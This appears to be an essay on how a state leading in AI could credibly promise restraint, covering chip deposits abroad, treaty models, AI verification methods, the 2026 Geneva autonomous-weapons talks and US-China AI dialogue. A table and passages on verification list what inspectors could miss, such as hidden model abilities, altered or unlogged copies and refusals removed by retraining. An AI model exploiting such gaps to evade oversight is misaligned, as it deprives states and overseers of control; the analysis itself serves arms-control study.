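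Tying hands can work in principle because it penalizes a state only if that state breaks its promise. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from the breach.

Losing chips held abroad would be a more concrete penalty. The United States could keep using the chips remotely for ordinary work, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. This avoids a problem with deposits returned on a fixed date, which is that an aggressive state could wait for its money and then attack. Deciding how many chips are enough would still be hard, because a country that AI had made enormously rich might not mind losing them.

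The weapons in the last row, which Patell and Guest call "active shields", would need software that can detect whether an attack has happened. The owner might trick the software into unlocking them to start a war, or an enemy might trick it into keeping them locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters a certain country's airspace, requires only the missile's location. But rivals would also have to check that most of the arsenal had these limits and that nobody was building replacements without them.

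A foreclosure guarantee could also apply to the AI, which would refuse any request to help destroy another state. The model might still invent technologies that its owner could then use to destroy a state without the model's help. A guarantee broad enough to prevent this would block much useful research, probably including some medical research. The model would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacks the guarantee, and nobody knows how to make that refusal last over many generations of models.

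Patell and Guest also consider punishments that start automatically, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike. Their precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept the result. An automatic penalty can still depend on other states to enforce it.

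### Which measures seem feasible

Most of the measures that Patell and Guest think the United States could start soon are ordinary policy. Officials could talk regularly with rivals, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and presidents could appoint commanders with a record of caution. The Pentagon could give more members of Congress access to its most secret weapons programmes. No single measure would be enough, but several together might be.

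A 2014 bill would have required consultation over combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-directed first strike, which could involve no soldiers and end in an afternoon. Covert operations are another gap, because a president can limit notice of them to eight leaders in Congress. Patell and Guest would tighten that exception.

They regard the chips abroad, the active shields and the automatic punishments as speculative, and think the United States would be very unlikely to accept them today. If a rival is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage and will want to use it, they think credible restraint would need both a large policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the more realistic case, in which the rival is uncertain. The advantage might also be temporary, so a promise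 might need to last only until the rival caught up.

Even announcing restraint is risky, because new rules for AI weapons may suggest that the United States will soon have them. The promise is also narrow, because it only rules out destroying another state as an independent country. A state could keep it and still bully a small neighbour or crash its currency.

### When a preventive war would pay

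An invented example shows how uncertainty can discourage preventive war. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 0.2 chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 0.5 chance that the leading state will get it if it is possible, and a 0.3 chance that the leader will then use it to destroy the rival. The rival would lose 100 if destroyed and 20 in a preventive war that would certainly remove the danger. Its expected loss without a preventive war is 3 (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 100), so it does better by not attacking.

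The expected loss from waiting is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 3. This is far less than 20, so the rival does better to wait. If the rival is certain of all three, the expected loss is 100, and it does better to go to war. The table shows cases in between.

| Advantage is possible | Leader gets it | Leader uses it to destroy the rival | Expected loss from waiting | Does war pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
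| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 15 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 30 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 15 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 | Yes |

Signals of restraint mainly affect the third column. They are hardly needed to prevent a war in the first row, but in the third row, halving the rival's fear could be enough to prevent one. War is worthwhile only if the overall chance of destruction exceeds 20/100, which is the harm from war (20) divided by the harm from destruction (100). Patell and Guest derive the same threshold for the risk that a peaceful government later turns aggressive.

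Limited sabotage could still tempt the rival. If the rival lost only 2 by carrying it out, and it worked as well as a war, the rival would be better off doing it even in the first row, unless the leader persuaded it that the 0.3 was really below 0.2. Real governments also don't know these numbers, and a frightened one may exaggerate all three.

### Banning a purpose or inspecting a material

Treaties let several states accept limits together, and there are two models for controlling dual-use technology. One, used in the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, is to ban certain purposes. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states from holding germs and toxins in types and quantities with "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not a weapon.

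The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it thought inspections would miss cheats and expose companies' secrets.

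The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 combines a similar ban with inspections. States must declare their weapons and the factories that make certain chemicals, and an international organisation inspects them. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, including those of the United States and Russia. But Syria kept some capability back when it joined in 2013, and investigators found that it had used sarin in 2017.

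Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agree not to build any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises help with it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers and check that none is missing. They can also learn a lot about what uranium is for by testing a sample, because fuel for most power stations contains about 3 to 5% uranium-235, while a weapon usually needs about 90%.

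The idea of banning a purpose carries over quite well to AI. States could promise not to use AI for unprovoked attacks on another country's hospitals or banks, while leaving every medical use legal. But the UN Charter already forbids aggressive war, so such a rule would add little if nobody could check compliance.

The idea of counting a scarce material also applies to AI, with chips in place of uranium. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre needs many thousands. However, chips don't need anything like enrichment before they can be put to military use. The same chip can search for new drugs or plan a war, and it looks the same to an inspector either way. A state can also copy a finished model in minutes, which it cannot do with plutonium.

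Another weakness of the nuclear bargain as a precedent is that the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on everyone else. For advanced AI, the United States and China are the states that most need limits. The chemical convention is a better model in this respect because its rules are the same for every member. But the great powers had come to think chemical weapons were of limited use, and they clearly do not think that about AI.

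### What inspectors could see

Counting chips helps estimate how large a model a state could train. Suppose inspectors confirm that a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the site could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A treaty could forbid training runs that use more than a set number of operations.

But the inspectors would not know whether the resulting model would be used for medicine or war. A limit on training also wouldn't stop a government from misusing a model it already had. Researchers have proposed several other methods that would reveal different information.

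| Method | What outsiders could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity records | Large data centres and their power use | What the computers are doing |
| Chip registers and site visits | How many chips a declared site has | Chips at secret sites |
| Devices in or beside the chips | Whether many chips are working together on a large training run | The purpose of the run |
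| Repeating samples of the training | Whether the declared data and program produced the declared model | Training on other computers |
| Testing the finished model | What the model can do and what it refuses | Hidden abilities and altered copies |
| Logs of use | What people ask a declared copy to do | Requests to an unlogged copy |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | The purpose, if someone knows it and talks | Plans that very few people know about |

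The developer would save the model at many points during training. Inspectors would choose some of the stretches between these points at random, rerun them on a computer that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If the developer had lied about 2% of the stretches, checking 100 of them would expose at least one lie about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98^100). This would catch a developer that had secretly trained a declared model on weapons data, but it would not reveal a military purpose if the model had been trained only on ordinary books and programs, because a model can learn to plan a war from those too.

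Drawing on work by Baker and colleagues, Patell and Guest point out that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about lack the dangerous ability or will refuse to use it, and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Proving the second claim might require intrusive tracking of computing power across the country. Even the first could become false a week after a test confirms it, since retraining can remove a model's refusals.

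The need for secrecy limits all the methods that reveal the most about purpose. A full log of what an army asks its AI would reveal its war plans, and a competitor might learn how to build a better model by looking closely at a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that reports only whether it has found a violation, but this would help only if both sides trusted it.

Verification is likely to work best for rules about size and number, such as a limit on training runs. It is much less useful for rules about how AI is used, which would address political misuse directly. A treaty could include both kinds of rules. Inspectors would check the limits on computing, while each state would rely on its spies, and on dissenters in the other state, to discover how the other uses its AI.

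### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The most advanced international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on possible elements of new rules before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules would be binding.

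At the conference, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The treaty has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Several formal meetings that week were also cancelled after Russia objected to the procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

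After overnight talks, the members gave the expert group two more years on 21 November. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the group may now develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

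InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs did this in 1997 and 2008 and quickly got strong treaties, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, so even willing members may leave once they feel threatened.

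Even a strong agreement in 2028 would cover only a small part of political misuse. It would probably not apply to an AI that ranks targets for a person to approve, as in the war with Iran, or to one that plans an invasion or trades on secret information.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI covers a wider subject but produces only voluntary statements, and the largest powers have been losing interest. The United States and China both supported the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the one from Seoul in 2024, and both countries declined to sign the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed.

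### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two leading AI powers have made more progress with each other than in these larger forums. At a September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would count, or what each side would have to reveal.

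VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on how the two governments might use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks they would be likely to use it if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would include deliberate attacks as well as accidents, and thinks both leaders should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

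A channel of this kind could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that it wasn't an attack. But a government that had ordered such an attack could also call and claim it was a mistake.

The topics US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has named for the talks also concern dangers other than political misuse. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* lists uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. These are sensible topics because both governments fear these dangers. Political misuse is harder to discuss, since each government would have to accept limits on what it might want to do to the other.

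Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the trip, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue at the meeting, including by sharing good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he claimed that the two governments want a person to take part in any decision to start a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

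The Chinese account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relies on the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that more than a week later, neither government had explained how the pledge on military decisions would work.

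Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, Shenzhen extends that idea to all major military operations. But this standard is easy to meet, since a leader who personally ordered an AI-planned invasion would satisfy it completely. Neither side gives anything up by stating it, and neither can easily check whether the other complies.

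Other disagreements between the US and China make stronger promises difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. At the summit, Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), whereas China wants the UN to have a central role. Chris McGuire, a former US security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can support. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

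### Financial attacks fall between the agreements

No treaty appears to deal specifically with AI-enabled financial attacks by states. The closest binding rule is in the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, which requires members to avoid manipulating exchange rates to gain an unfair competitive advantage. That rule might cover a government that used an AI to hold down its own currency, but it is unlikely to cover one that attacked a rival's bank shares. The Fund has never formally found a member in breach of this rule.

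In 2015 the UN General Assembly endorsed broader but voluntary norms on hacking, including one that states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure through computer networks. A later UN report gives financial services as an example of such infrastructure. The norm would apply to an attack that locked a bank's computers, with or without AI, but it does not clearly apply to bets on the bank's shares, false rumours about it, or altered data that makes trading models fail.

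A narrow agreement on financial markets may be more realistic than one on military matters. The United States and China would both suffer if people stopped trusting market data, because American banks handle payments for much of the world and China holds large foreign investments. The two countries could promise not to corrupt the records of banks and exchanges, and their financial regulators could share trading records after a suspicious crash. North Korea would have less reason to join because it has much less to lose.

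### Medical benefits as an inducement

A state that leads in AI could offer cures in exchange for limits. Patell and Guest observe that adversaries also gain if American AI helps to eradicate diseases, which may offset some of their fear of it. In the third row of the illustration, the rival expects to lose 30 by waiting and 20 by going to war. If waiting also brought it medicines worth more than 10, which a war would cut off, waiting would become the better choice.

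Health agreements offer some evidence that this kind of exchange can work. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford. Four years later, members of the World Health Organization agreed on a system in which countries share flu samples and manufacturers provide vaccines, money or other help in return. But sharing samples is a much smaller concession than limiting armed forces.

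The effect of sharing depends heavily on what the leader shares. If it shares a drug's formula and trial results, patients benefit and the leader can't take the knowledge back, which is reassuring but leaves it unable to withdraw the gift if the other state breaks its promises. If it shares access to an AI on its own servers, it can withdraw that access, but the offer may look like a threat to people's health. Handing over the model itself would spread its military uses along with the medical ones.

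A reasonable division would be to share finished medicines with everyone and offer research access in exchange for inspections. A state that cheated could then lose the chance to develop new drugs, but its patients would keep the treatments they already had.

Even so, this exchange mostly limits the states that receive the benefits. It does not stop the leader from misusing its own AI, and a wealthy rival with strong laboratories may not need the help. To limit itself, the leader would also have to give something up. For example, it could run part of its medical research on chips in the receiving countries, which could seize the chips if the leader attacked them. This would combine benefit-sharing with Patell and Guest's reducible cost, although the United States is currently moving to keep chips away from China, not to put them under other countries' control.

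### Evidence that agreement is possible

A joint trial of verification would teach states more than another declaration. The United States and China could each open one ordinary data centre to the other's inspectors and agree on a simple rule, such as a limit on the size of any training run. Each host would secretly break the rule on some days, and the inspectors would try to identify those days. If they caught most violations without learning trade secrets, a treaty on computing limits would look practical. The hosts could then try to hide a forbidden use of an existing model. If the inspectors usually missed it, states would know that they could verify limits on training size but would need other evidence of how models were used.

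The incident channel could show whether the two governments are honest with each other. It would be a good sign if one reported an embarrassing accident before the other discovered it, and a bad sign if both used the channel only to complain. In Geneva, the important question for 2028 is whether the United States and Russia will accept binding rules on weapons they want.

The strongest evidence of restraint would be a leading state giving up a real advantage, letting its rivals verify this, and keeping to the arrangement under its next government. If states promise only what they already intended to do, or leave an agreement as soon as it becomes inconvenient, their rivals will have little reason to trust their promises about a far more powerful AI.
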